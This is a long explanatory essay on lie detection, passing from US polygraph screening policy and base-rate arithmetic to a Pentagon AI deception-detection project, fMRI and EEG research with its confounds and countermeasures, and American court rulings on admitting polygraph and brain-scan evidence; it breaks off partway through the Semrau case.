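United States law restricts polygraph screening most where the base rate of wrongdoing is probably highest. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally restricts employers' use of the polygraph to screen job applicants, but as the Congressional Research Service explains, it exempts government employers testing their own staff. It also lets the federal government test many contractors in intelligence, atomic weapons work and other secret programmes. A shop worried about theft by its cashiers therefore faces restrictions that don't apply to an agency looking for spies, though such theft is presumably much more common than espionage.

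Until 1999, the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, used the polygraph only to investigate specific events. In 1998, US intelligence found evidence suggesting that China had stolen weapons secrets from the laboratories, and President Clinton ordered the department to strengthen its counterintelligence. The department began by screening about 800 employees in high-risk programmes. It soon proposed testing 3,000, and Congress then told it to test 13,000. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, said 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the following year. Many of the laboratories' scientists objected throughout that the test was unscientific.

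In 2001 Congress told the Department of Energy to redesign its polygraph programme to take account of the National Research Council's forthcoming findings. In 2003 the council's committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening in federal agencies. Spencer Abraham, the energy secretary, at first proposed to keep screening anyway, arguing that this was compatible with the findings because the department used a failed test only to trigger further investigation. Senators from both parties objected, and the department gradually cut back its screening.

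The department's final rule, in 2006, ended routine screening of employees without a specific cause. An employee would face a test if, for example, a counterintelligence review suggested secret dealings with a foreign power, or if another agency required a test for a joint assignment. The rule also kept some random testing. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007. According to the Congressional Research Service, Abraham's plan would have made an estimated 20,000 or more employees subject to testing, though the department never tested nearly that many.

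Other parts of the government, however, expanded their use of the polygraph. By 2008 the Pentagon was conducting more screening tests and had begun hiring outside contractors for them. In 2025 the Trump administration turned to the polygraph to find people who talked to the press. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026), the FBI's director, Kash Patel, ordered tests for more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail, as well as other employees. At the Department of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem ordered widespread testing, which reportedly included the acting head of the federal disaster agency.

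In August 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the 1,500 to 2,000 officers and officials who coordinate US military operations and war plans. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* (Swan, Entous and Haberman) reports that the investigators asked them whether they had given classified information to journalists, and specifically whether they had revealed that the war with Iran was depleting US munitions. The tests were apparently also meant to discourage others from talking, according to ABP Live's *Pentagon Conducts Polygraph Tests On 50 US Military Staff*.

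A leak inquiry falls between a theft investigation and general screening. Investigators can ask directly about a known disclosure, but most of the people they test are innocent. Suppose that one of the 50 was the source and that the test worked as well as in the strict example above. The source would have an 80 percent chance of failing. Each of the other 49 would have a 16 percent chance, so about eight of them would fail on average. Someone who failed would have roughly a 9 percent chance of being the source. That is far higher than 0.5 percent and might justify a closer look at phone records, but it would be a poor reason to end a career. If the source was among the many untested staff, every fail would be a false alarm.

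Later in 2026, the Justice Department used the test differently, to press a leaker to confess. Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, called a meeting of political appointees from the department's leadership offices. According to The Daily Beast, citing Bloomberg, Fox told the group that one of them was a leaker and gave them 48 hours to confess, after which they could face polygraph tests. A department spokesperson defended the warning, saying that leaks can endanger investigations and national security. The warning could have worked without anyone taking a test, as long as the leaker believed that the machine would expose him.

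### The Pentagon's plans for AI analysis

Software might read the signals better than human examiners can. DCSA, the Defense Department's vetting agency, has been working on a replacement for the traditional polygraph, but its account of the project has changed. Declassified slides cited in a 2026 Military Times investigation show that DCSA, the Air Force and university laboratories had worked since 2019 on AI models to detect emotion and "deceptive speech". The Air Force trained one early model on text from Twitter and Reddit. A flowchart from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while language models analyse his words, voice and face.

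In July 2026 a Pentagon official was still promoting the approach, telling reporters that AI-based analysis would provide standardised and objective results and support human investigators without replacing them. Later that year, after reporters asked about criticism from scientists and lawyers, DCSA said that its active research did not include generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of voices and facial expressions. The agency declined to explain the decision.

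The denial didn't address other kinds of model that look for deception in speech or writing. Budget documents give the project's cost as $31 million and list AI "scoring algorithms" and "decision aids", along with thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow. A program that scores polygraph charts doesn't have to be generative or a language model, so DCSA could be developing one without contradicting its statement.

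The National Research Council thought that computers could in principle get more out of a polygraph chart than examiners do, as they have in some areas of medicine. But it found no convincing evidence that any existing program did so. A Johns Hopkins University laboratory claimed success with a scoring program but didn't give the council enough detail to check, despite repeated requests.

The newer models could have the same weaknesses as the older research. The Pentagon official said that their training data came mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers, who have little in common with a spy facing prison. The Military Times reports that, in research, AI has about a 50:50 chance of spotting a lie from speech, voices and faces. One slide gives a target of 75 percent accuracy for interpreting an interviewee's feelings. Even if a program detected lies that well, catching 75 percent of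 liars and clearing 75 percent of truthful people, it would flag about 2,500 of the 10,000 employees in the committee's example, and only 7 or 8 of those flagged would be spies. Investigators might also trust its verdict too readily because it comes from a computer.

### Admissions, deterrence and the inert machine

Defenders of polygraph screening mainly argue that people confess during the examination, or behave better because they expect one. They usually put little weight on the machine's ability to pick out spies.

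Security officials in several agencies told the National Research Council that the polygraph was far more useful than background checks for uncovering disqualifying behaviour. A 1983 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the National Security Agency's adjudicators cared more about what people admitted during a test than about the result. O'Neill, who is sceptical of the polygraph's accuracy, also writes that when an examiner suggests a chart shows an anomaly, strong applicants sometimes volunteer security lapses, undeclared relationships, or decades-old drug use. A background investigator might never have found these.

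The deterrence argument is that a potential spy may not apply for a job that involves polygraph tests, and an employee may hesitate to copy a file. Deterrence doesn't require an accurate test, or even one that many people fail. The committee believed that screening probably has some deterrent effect, and that random tests may deter more than predictable ones. But it was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" on what produces deterrence. Fear of a false accusation can also drive away loyal scientists. An expert panel that reported to the House intelligence committee in 2000 found very negative attitudes to the polygraph at the weapons laboratories, though it still considered the test an essential part of counterintelligence.

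These benefits might be real even if the machine detected nothing. If an agency replaced its polygraphs with convincing fakes that measured nothing, and nobody found out, an applicant who expected the machine to expose his drug use would have the same reason to admit it. Psychologists call this kind of sham lie detector a "bogus pipeline". Admissions are the evidence that agencies most often give for the polygraph's value, and a fake might produce just as many. The committee accepted that true admissions are valuable wherever they come from, but said it was impossible to tell whether the agencies' results reflected the test's accuracy or only its "mystique".

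The committee's proposed experiment, in which some examiners would unknowingly read somebody else's chart, could help to settle this if the agency also compared how much people admitted when the examiner had their real chart and when the examiner didn't. If both groups admitted the same amount, the agency would know that it was paying for an interrogation technique. That might still be worth the money, but the agency would have no reason to act on the chart of someone who admitted nothing.

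Admissions also come from the wrong people. A nervous applicant may confess to having tried drugs when young, which again raises the question of whether past drug use predicts anything, while a committed spy has strong reasons to say nothing. The National Research Council thought that lenient screening might prompt some confessions and deter some people, but was unlikely to uncover a spy who was not deterred and did not confess.

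Another defence is that agencies don't rely on the polygraph alone. Energy Department rules forbade any adverse decision based solely on a test result. Under such a rule, lenient screening can look worthwhile. In the committee's example, which assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, the agency would investigate 41 people and find 2 spies, a result that would delight most counterintelligence services. At 0.80, it would have to investigate about 210 people to find the same 2 spies. The example also assumes that investigators would recognise a spy. As far as the committee could learn, the Energy Department's follow-up investigations almost always cleared people who had failed the test, unless they had confessed to something during the examination.

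The committee could not find written standards, at the Energy Department or anywhere else, for combining a polygraph result with other evidence. Using the test as one input among several mainly protects people who fail, because agencies don't normally investigate further when someone passes. For people who pass, the polygraph can be the last check.

### What a pass is worth

The National Research Council spoke to polygraph and counterintelligence officials in several agencies and found a widespread belief that someone who passes is cleared of suspicion. The Energy Department relied on a similar belief in 1999 when it justified screening by saying that the polygraph could help it grant interim clearances quickly and resolve open questions about an employee's loyalty.

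In the 10,000-employee example, the agency learns almost nothing from a pass at the lenient threshold. Before the test, 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass, 8 in 9,959 are, or about 1 in 1,245. A pass at the strict threshold means more, since only about 1 in 4,200 of those who pass is a spy, but that threshold also puts 1,598 loyal people under suspicion.

The best-known American case is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed two polygraph examinations while spying for the Soviet Union. One case can't establish how accurate the test is, because nobody knows how many spies the test has caught or deterred. But his passes are not surprising. At the lenient threshold in the example, a spy has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and therefore a 64 percent chance of passing two if the results are independent. The actual chance may be higher, since whatever helped him pass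 the first test may help him again.

The committee estimated that if Hanssen had taken three tests like the FBI's during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before failing one, even without using countermeasures. Failing would only have put him among many loyal colleagues who had also failed.

Passed polygraph tests can give an agency a false sense of security. It may then carry out fewer reinvestigations and pay less attention to odd behaviour, which would help the people it is looking for. But admissions and deterrence depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and the more an agency encourages this belief, the more likely its own security officers are to share it.

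Agencies can also depend less on deciding who is trustworthy. The Commission on Science and Security, which reviewed the Energy Department's laboratories in 2002, recommended much less polygraph screening, along with changes in management and technology. The National Research Council welcomed this approach because such changes, if they worked, would make espionage harder to commit and easier to notice, and so limit the damage from a spy who had passed every test.

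## Can brain scans detect lies better than the polygraph?

A polygraph records the body's responses while someone answers questions. Brain scanners seemed better because they record brain activity as the person produces each answer. As Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues explain in *Functional MRI-based lie detection* (2014), a scan measures changes connected with thinking as well as emotion, so it could in principle detect the process of deception itself.

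In laboratory experiments, brain scans have detected lies about as well as the polygraph, or somewhat better. Nobody has shown that they do better with real suspects, and researchers still struggle to tell whether the signal comes from lying or from something that often accompanies it.

### From blood flow to a verdict

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds. Oxygen-rich blood affects a magnetic field slightly differently from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects the difference. It repeats the measurement every few seconds for thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels.

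The whole brain is always active, so a single scan reveals little about what someone is thinking. Researchers therefore compare brain activity in two conditions. In one early experiment, they gave volunteers two playing cards and told them to deny having one and admit having the other. The volunteers then lay in the scanner while a series of cards appeared on a screen. The researchers attributed the difference in brain activity between the lies and the truthful answers to deception. Andrew Kozel and colleagues staged a mock theft instead. Their volunteers took a ring or a watch, put it in a locker, and then denied having taken either, so one denial was a lie and the other was true.

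In nearly all of these experiments, people lied because the researchers told them to. That makes it easy to establish which statements are lies, but the lies are strange because the volunteer is lying to someone who asked her to, about something that doesn't matter to her.

Individual scans are noisy, so most studies report averages over a group. Farah and colleagues combined the results of 23 studies and found several regions that were active during lies in more studies than chance would explain. These included parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and of the parietal cortex, further back. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

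The usual explanation is that lying takes extra mental work, and the scanner detects that effort. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a review of the field, the basic assumption is that the truth is the natural answer, so a liar has to hold it back. The liar also has to keep two versions of events in mind.

An investigator can't use a group average to determine whether a particular person lied. Some researchers therefore trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled scans which patterns go with lies and then label new scans. Two analyses of one early dataset reported that classifiers could identify individual answers as lies or truths with 78 and 88 percent accuracy. However, the button press for a truthful answer was much less common in that experiment than the one for a lie, so the programs may have learned only to distinguish rare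 button presses from common ones.

Other studies pooled each person's answers and reported accuracies between 69 and 100 percent. Most of these figures come from an easier task than an investigator's, because the researchers knew that every volunteer had told both lies and truths and only had to work out which were which. An officer questioning the clerk about the stolen bag has to work out whether she lied at all.

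Kozel's group later tried this harder task. They gave 36 people a mock-crime test and kept only the 25 whose lies the scanner had identified. Some of the 25 then committed a second mock crime and others didn't, but all of them denied it. The test flagged everyone who had committed the second crime, along with 67 percent of those who hadn't.

Suppose the police gave 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects a brain scan test that flags every guilty person and 67 percent of innocent people. It would flag 167 people, 60 percent of them guilty, which is only slightly better than the 50 percent the police started with. Farah and colleagues calculate that if only one person in 101 were lying, the test would flag 68 people, 67 of them truthful. A pass would be far more informative if the test really caught every guilty person, but that result comes from a small experiment that had already excluded the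 people whose lies the scanner missed.

Meijer and Verschuere (2017), in *Deception detection based on neuroimaging*, give this experiment an accuracy index of 0.79, compared with the National Research Council's median of 0.86 for laboratory polygraph tests. They found no other fMRI study of instructed lying that reported both how many liars it caught and how many truthful people it cleared.

### Why an active region doesn't identify a lie

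Even if a brain region became active whenever someone lied, its activity wouldn't prove that a person was lying, just as a fever doesn't prove that someone has influenza. Treating it as proof is the kind of mistake neuroscientists call reverse inference. How strongly the activity indicates lying depends on how often the region is active for other reasons. The regions in the lie detection studies are active for many other reasons, including paying attention, remembering things and holding back a habitual response.

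Jonathan Hakun and colleagues had people choose a number between 3 and 8 and then deny having chosen it. The chosen number produced more activity than the others in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. But the same thing happened when the volunteers just looked at the numbers without answering questions. Only three people took part, but all three showed the effect. Matthias Gamer and colleagues had volunteers memorise a banknote and a playing card, and later showed them these items among others. The volunteers only pressed a button to show they had seen each item, so they had no opportunity to lie. Their brains still responded more strongly to the memorised items, in regions that earlier studies had linked to deception.

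These results also matter for the ring-and-watch experiment, because taking the ring makes it memorable, and the thief's brain may respond to the question about the ring whether or not he lies. Farah and colleagues concluded that their meta-analysis might partly be measuring attention and memory.

Researchers can rule out differences in memorability by asking every question twice and having the volunteer answer truthfully once and falsely once. Meijer and Verschuere think this format isolates deception well. However, it doesn't show that the effort of holding something back always signals a lie, and they describe a case in which that matters.

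In 2003 a British court convicted a 42-year-old woman of a crime against a child in her care. She served her sentence and maintained her innocence. Four years after the conviction, the psychiatrist Sean Spence scanned her brain while she pressed buttons to agree or disagree with statements about the incident. In an earlier experiment, Spence had scanned 10 people while they lied and told the truth about everyday matters, such as whether they had made their beds. Lying coincided with activity in regions involved in holding back a response. The woman showed similar activity when she endorsed her accusers' version of events. Spence inferred that she was lying when she agreed that she had committed the crime, and that her brain responded as if she were innocent.

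But she had been denying the crime for years. If she was guilty, the denial might have become automatic, and she might have had to suppress it to say "yes". The same scan would then point to her guilt. Nobody knows whether practice can reverse the pattern in this way, but it does seem to weaken it, and suspects who expect to be questioned have good reason to practise. In an early fMRI study, memorised lies produced less activity than unpractised ones in all but one of the regions researchers had linked to deception.

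Truthful answers can also take effort. Someone describing an assault may have to control strong emotions, and a test that detects this control could misclassify a true account as a lie. Some liars may show little sign of effort. In a study of offenders with antisocial personality disorder, which is related to psychopathy, many did not show the typical prefrontal response when they lied as instructed.

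### A lie detector that also responds to selfishness

The experiments by Hakun and Gamer raised the possibility that lie detectors respond to something other than lying. Lee, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024) by training a classifier to recognise lies and then applying it to choices that involved no lying.

The researchers scanned 33 people who played two games for money. In both games, the player saw two ways of dividing some money with a partner. Option A might give the player $10 and the partner $7, and option B the reverse. The partner chose between the options without seeing the amounts, knowing only what the player's message said. In the deception game, the player had to send one of two factual claims, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which in this case would be a lie. In the control game, the message only stated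 a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A player trying to get the $10 therefore had to lie in the deception game but not in the control game. Players recommended the option that paid them more 54.6 percent of the time when it required a lie and 61.9 percent when it didn't, so the prospect of lying deterred some of them.

Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on brain scans from the deception game. For each person, they gave it one image averaged over all that person's lies and another averaged over the honest messages, and it labelled the images correctly 78.8 percent of the time. They then used the same classifier on the control game, in which nobody lied. It distinguished selfish messages from generous ones 69.7 percent of the time, which is not a statistically significant drop. It was no better than guessing at distinguishing lies from messages that were selfish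 but not deceptive.

Much of what the scanner detected was common to both games, so the first result alone could give the false impression that it detected lies with almost 80 percent accuracy. The common element could be selfishness, but it could also be thinking about what the partner will believe, or unease about breaking a social norm.

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the shared signal. Their classifier is a list of weights, one for each voxel, which can be written *b*. It multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. A second list, *C*, records how strongly activity in each voxel goes along with selfish choices in the control game. The correction subtracts from *b* the part that points in the same direction as *C*:

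b′ = b − [(C · b) / (C · C)] C

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. After the subtraction, C · b′ is zero, so the new score no longer rises or falls with selfishness in the data used for the correction. The corrected classifier could still detect lies in people it hadn't learned from, which suggests that some of the signal was more specific to deception.

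But the corrected classifier detected lies only weakly. Both classifiers were tested on single decisions, which are harder to classify than averages. The original classifier's accuracy index for telling lies from honest messages was only 0.566, and the corrected one's was 0.560. For telling lies from selfish messages that weren't deceptive, the corrected classifier reached 0.533, which was statistically better than guessing but would be useless for judging a suspect. The method also corrects only for what the control game contains. A classifier corrected for selfishness might still respond to fear or mental effort, and researchers would need another control task to find out.

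Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, set out to detect selfish motives behind lies that benefit both the liar and someone else. As with Kant's merchant, the conduct doesn't reveal the motive. They compared each person's brain activity during these lies with that person's activity during purely selfish and purely altruistic lies, focusing on the medial prefrontal cortex. They interpreted a closer resemblance to the selfish pattern as a more selfish motive. People with a closer resemblance also told the mutually beneficial lies faster, which offers some support for this interpretation. But selfish and mutually beneficial lies both bring the liar a gain, so the resemblance might come from expecting that gain, even in someone who lied mainly to help the other person.

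*Resting-state functional connectivity of social brain regions predicts motivated dishonesty* (2022) uses scans of people at rest to predict how dishonest they will be, rather than to detect a single lie. An agency would like such a test, but a tendency to cheat in an experiment is very different from a tendency to sell secrets.

### Recognition in brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It locates brain activity less precisely than fMRI but can track changes over fractions of a second. When a rare or significant item appears among less interesting ones, the recording shows a positive wave, called the P300, about 300 milliseconds later. For instance, if every fifth tone in a series is lower than the rest, the low tones produce a larger P300.

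Around 1990, two groups of researchers began using the P300 wave in concealed information tests. One group, Emanuel Donchin and his student Lawrence Farwell, developed a method that became known as brain fingerprinting, according to *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection*. If the examiner shows pictures of several possible murder weapons, the one the killer used should produce a larger P300 than the others in someone who recognises it.

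Like other concealed information tests, this one detects recognition, not lying, so a murderer could produce the wave without saying anything. Someone may also feel sure he recognises a face he has never seen, and a test that responds to the feeling of recognition could wrongly register this as knowledge.

Meijer and Verschuere give pooled accuracy figures for laboratory concealed information tests with each kind of measurement:

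| Measurement | People tested | Accuracy index |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 3,863 | 0.85 |
| EEG | 646 | 0.88 |
| fMRI | 134 | 0.94 |

The high fMRI figure comes from only four studies, and nobody had independently checked the results on new people. Meijer and Verschuere cautiously conclude that fMRI can probably match the polygraph in this kind of test. They also point out that the P300 and skin conductance seem to reflect the same psychological process, attention to something significant. Recording from the scalp instead of the fingers may therefore add little information.

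Researchers have also used EEG to study lying itself. PsyPost's *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* describes an experiment in which brain signals connected with attention and preparation grew stronger after people were cued to lie. That fits the theory that lying takes effort, but people can also concentrate hard before giving a difficult truthful answer.

### A direct comparison with the polygraph

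Comparing figures from separate studies can be misleading, because the studies use different tasks and people. In 2008 and 2009, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested the same 28 volunteers with both fMRI and the polygraph. Each volunteer secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and denied it in both sessions. Three fMRI experts then studied the scans, and three experienced polygraph examiners studied the charts, all without knowing the numbers.

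At least two of the three fMRI experts picked the right number for 24 of the 28 people. The polygraph examiners did so for 20. An expert who guessed would have a one in six chance of being right. When the researchers analysed every expert's verdicts separately, the advantage for fMRI was statistically significant.

The evidence that fMRI does better is weaker if one counts people instead of verdicts. Counting people seems fairer because three experts looking at the same scan are not three independent tests. The fMRI panel was right and the polygraph panel wrong about seven people, and the reverse was true of three. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

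The two panels agreed on a number for 17 people and were right every time. The researchers suggested that using both instruments might reduce false accusations. But with six possible numbers, two panels that make unrelated mistakes will seldom choose the same wrong one. The clerk in the theft inquiry either took the bag or didn't, so two instruments can much more easily give the same wrong answer.

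Everyone in the experiment was hiding a number, so it couldn't show how often either method accuses an honest person. The volunteers had little to fear from being caught, which may have disadvantaged the polygraph, since it depends on arousal. The task was also much like the one in which Hakun's volunteers responded to their chosen number without saying anything, so the scans may have revealed which number mattered to the volunteer without detecting the lie about it. No Lie MRI, a company that sold brain-scan lie detection, paid for part of the study.

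None of these volunteers had been trained to beat the scanner, but those in *Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2010) had. An fMRI test for concealed information was correct for every participant when they used no countermeasures, but its accuracy fell to 33 percent when they did. Farah and colleagues also mention unpublished experiments in which people concealed memories from a classifier, reducing its accuracy from well above chance to chance level.

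EEG tests are also vulnerable to countermeasures. *The effect of mental countermeasures* describes a newer procedure, the complex trial protocol, that has resisted several of them. But Meijer and Verschuere cite an independent study of this protocol as evidence that countermeasures can reduce accuracy.

Giorgio Ganis, who led the fMRI experiment, told Inverse that fMRI was "not reliably better" than measures such as skin conductance (*2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test*). He put its laboratory accuracy in the high-80-percent range, close to what polygraph advocates claim for their method.

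### Are field trials all that is missing?

The companies No Lie MRI and Cephos began selling brain-scan lie detection in 2006, before most of this research was done. No Lie MRI used a method from the laboratory of Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cephos used one from Kozel's laboratory. According to Farah and colleagues, No Lie MRI recommended its service for fighting insurance fraud, increasing public trust in political leaders and "risk reduction in dating". In *Functional MRI Lie Detection*, Simpson (2008) wrote that the approach promised significantly greater accuracy than the polygraph, at least under carefully controlled laboratory conditions.

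Proponents of the technology accept that laboratory results aren't enough. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, call for impartial and comprehensive clinical trials, probably sponsored by several government agencies. On this view, fMRI lie detection is like a drug that has done well in early experiments but hasn't yet been tested in large trials with patients.

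Most volunteers in trials so far have been healthy, educated young adults. Larger trials could include older people, people with mental illnesses and people with criminal records, and more realistic trials could test lies that matter to the liar. These lies might even be easier to detect. *Deception research today* reports an experiment in which brain activity differed more between lies and truths when participants believed that a lie detector was switched on.

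But a trial with real suspects needs some way of finding out who lied, and fMRI has no advantage over the polygraph here. If researchers rely on confessions, they will tend to miss the scanner's errors, as in field studies of the polygraph. Meijer and Verschuere expect the trials to lead to the same decades-long argument as the polygraph unless the organisers decide in advance how to establish the truth independently.

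A well-designed trial could solve this problem, but unless researchers knew what the signal was, they couldn't tell whether it would persist in a spy who had rehearsed his story for years. Farah and colleagues would therefore first remove the confounds and test the method under more realistic conditions, including with countermeasures. They would invest heavily in real-world validation only if the method passed those tests. The experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this order, because a field trial of their original classifier might have produced a respectable accuracy figure without revealing that the classifier couldn't distinguish lying from open selfishness.

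Meijer and Verschuere credit fMRI with improving the theory of deception by drawing attention to the mental work involved in lying. For practical use, they prefer cheaper and simpler measures such as skin conductance. In their view, the way to solve the inference problem is to ask properly controlled questions, and an examiner can measure the responses with a pair of electrodes on the fingers.

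## How have courts treated lie-detector and brain-scan evidence?

American courts have mostly refused to let juries hear lie-detector results, though other parts of the government rely on the same tests. Judges have mainly objected that the test is unreliable, that it intrudes on the jury's job of deciding whom to believe, or that it violates the rights of the person tested. Rulings often combine these objections, but a more accurate test would not remove them all.

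### From general acceptance to the judge's own assessment

The best-known American rule came from a murder trial. In 1920 someone shot a doctor named R. W. Brown at his home in Washington. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), a history of the case, James Frye confessed to the police the next year, then told his lawyers he had made the confession up as part of a scheme to share the reward with a detective. After his alibi failed, the lawyers turned to William Marston, who gave Frye his blood pressure test in jail and concluded that the confession was false.

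The trial judge would not let Marston testify. By Marston's account, the judge objected that the test had taken place weeks before Frye gave evidence, and said it was too late when the defence offered to repeat it in court. In another account, the judge said that lie detection was not yet "a matter of common knowledge" and that juries had to decide who was truthful. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

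The appeal court upheld the conviction in a very short opinion. Judge Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. United States*, summarised the theory that the truth comes spontaneously, while a lie takes an effort that raises blood pressure. An innocent person's fear of the test, by contrast, was supposed to start high and then fade. Without assessing Marston's experiments, the court asked whether his method had gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and decided that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted it.

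Courts across the country adopted this standard, and some states still use it. A judge needs little scientific knowledge to apply it, but the result depends on who counts as part of the field. The National Research Council gives the example of bite-mark identification. If a judge consults only the dentists who match bite marks for police laboratories, they will probably say that everyone accepts the method. Similarly, polygraph examiners accept the polygraph much more readily than research psychologists do.

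The Supreme Court changed the federal rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a drug had caused birth defects. It held that federal judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is valid. The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) lists factors they should consider, including whether the theory is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the method has a known error rate. Judges may also ask whether the method has standards for its use. General acceptance still counts, but only as one factor.

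The polygraph does better under these factors than it did under *Frye*, though not well. Researchers can test it and have published many studies. But experts still dispute its error rate with real suspects, and practice varies from one examiner to another. Some federal appeals courts responded to *Daubert* by dropping their automatic bans and leaving the decision to trial judges. One of them stressed in 1995 that it was only removing its ban, not finding the polygraph valid. Another appeals court reaffirmed its ban in 1997.

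### The airman who passed

The Supreme Court considered the polygraph directly in 1998. Edward Scheffer, an airman in California, had volunteered as an informant in Air Force drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and, before the result came back, took a polygraph test. He denied having used drugs since joining the Air Force, and the Air Force examiner saw no sign of deception. The urine test then showed methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he must have taken the drug without knowing it, and he wanted to use the polygraph result to support this. Military Rule of Evidence 707 excluded all polygraph evidence, so he could not use it, and he was convicted.

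A military appeals court ruled 3–2 that the ban on polygraph evidence violated Scheffer's constitutional right to present a defence. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Justice Thomas (1998) wrote that a rule may keep out a defendant's evidence if it is not arbitrary or out of proportion to its purpose. He considered a complete ban a reasonable way to keep out unreliable evidence because experts disagreed so widely about the polygraph, with estimates of its accuracy ranging from 87 percent to little better than a coin toss. He also pointed out that Scheffer had been free to tell his story, and that the rule had stopped him only from bringing in an expert to make it more believable.

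Eight justices agreed on this point. Thomas gave two further reasons, but only three colleagues joined him. The first was that "the jury is the lie detector". An expert on fingerprints or DNA gives jurors facts they could not find out themselves, whereas a polygraph examiner gives them a second opinion on whether the witness is truthful. Jurors might defer to that opinion because it sounds scientific. The second was that each trial would turn into an argument about the polygraph itself, including the choice of questions, the examiner's skill and possible countermeasures.

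In a concurrence joined by three other justices, Justice Kennedy accepted the ban only because experts and courts disagreed about whether lie detectors were reliable. He doubted that a complete ban was wise and said that a later case might offer a stronger reason to admit the evidence. He also largely agreed with the dissent that the argument about the jury's role "demeans" jurors. So a majority of the Court never adopted the view that lie detectors intrude on the jury's role, although lawyers often associate that view with this case.

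Justice Stevens argued in dissent that courts were holding the polygraph to a higher standard than other evidence. Many studies put its accuracy at 85 to 90 percent, and even the studies its critics cited put it at 70 percent. Courts admit eyewitness testimony that is much weaker. They also let experts predict whether a murderer will be dangerous in future, even though such predictions may be wrong most of the time. Stevens described an experiment with 20 groups of four volunteers, each group including one "perpetrator". Leaving out inconclusive results, the polygraph examiner was right in 95 percent of cases and the eyewitness in 64 percent. The fingerprint expert made no errors but reached a conclusion in only a fifth of the cases.

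Stevens also argued that a pass deserves more trust than a fail, because the polygraph's errors are mostly false accusations. This is true if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Suppose 90 percent of guilty people and 30 percent of innocent people fail a test. If 100 guilty and 100 innocent people take it, 75 percent of those who fail are guilty, while about 88 percent of those who pass are innocent. But the advantage disappears when other evidence points strongly to guilt. If 180 of the 200 are guilty, 18 guilty people and only 14 innocent ones will pass. A court-martial that had already seen a positive urine test might reasonably have given Scheffer's pass little weight.

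A defendant can also choose which result to show. If a guilty man takes this test three times in private, he has a 27 percent chance of passing at least once, assuming the results are independent. His lawyer can then offer that pass to the court without mentioning any failures. This wasn't a problem in Scheffer's case, because the Air Force had asked for the test and supplied the examiner.

### Agreement in advance

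Some states let a jury hear polygraph evidence if both sides agreed to this before the test, in what lawyers call a stipulation. The prosecution might promise to accept a passing result if the suspect promises to let the jury hear about a failing one. Neither side knows the result when it signs, so the defendant can't take several tests and keep the best one. The parties can also choose the examiner and the questions together, which leaves less to argue about at trial.

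An agreement between the parties doesn't make the polygraph more accurate, so it is odd for a court that excludes the test as unreliable to admit it when both sides consent. Admitting the results by agreement makes more sense as a waiver, since the law often lets parties give up objections to evidence that could hurt them. Military Rule 707 was stricter and excluded the results even when both sides had agreed.

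*Frye's Backstory* reports that 29 states excluded polygraph results altogether in 2014, while 15 admitted them by agreement. New Mexico was the only state that routinely admitted them without an agreement, as it had been in 1998. Its experience shows that a court system can function with polygraph evidence, but not whether the evidence improves jury verdicts. These counts can go out of date because state courts and legislatures can change their rules.

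### Three brain scans that juries never saw

The companies that sold brain-scan lie detection hoped it would do better in court than the polygraph had. Simpson predicted in 2008 that the evidence would fail under both the *Frye* and *Daubert* standards, because nobody had tested the method in real cases or standardised it. Farah and colleagues count at least three attempts to use fMRI evidence in American courts from 2010 onwards, and judges rejected it under both standards.

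In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), a New York civil case, Cynette Wilson said that a temporary employment agency had stopped giving her work because she had complained of sexual harassment. A witness supported her account, and she wanted an expert from Cephos to tell the jury that a brain scan showed the witness was being truthful. The judge applied the *Frye* standard and excluded the scan, mainly because credibility is a matter for the jury and within jurors' ordinary understanding. That reason would apply even to a scanner that made no mistakes. He added that even a brief look at the research showed that scientists had not accepted the method.

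The federal court in *United States v. Semrau* (2010) looked more closely at the science. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, faced charges of defrauding public health insurance programmes through false billing, but said he had not meant to cheat. Cephos scanned him without the prosecution's knowledge. One scan indicated that he was truthful about one kind of billing, but another indicated that he was lying about a second kind. The company's head, Steven Laken, blamed tiredness and scanned him again with shorter questions, and Semrau passed.

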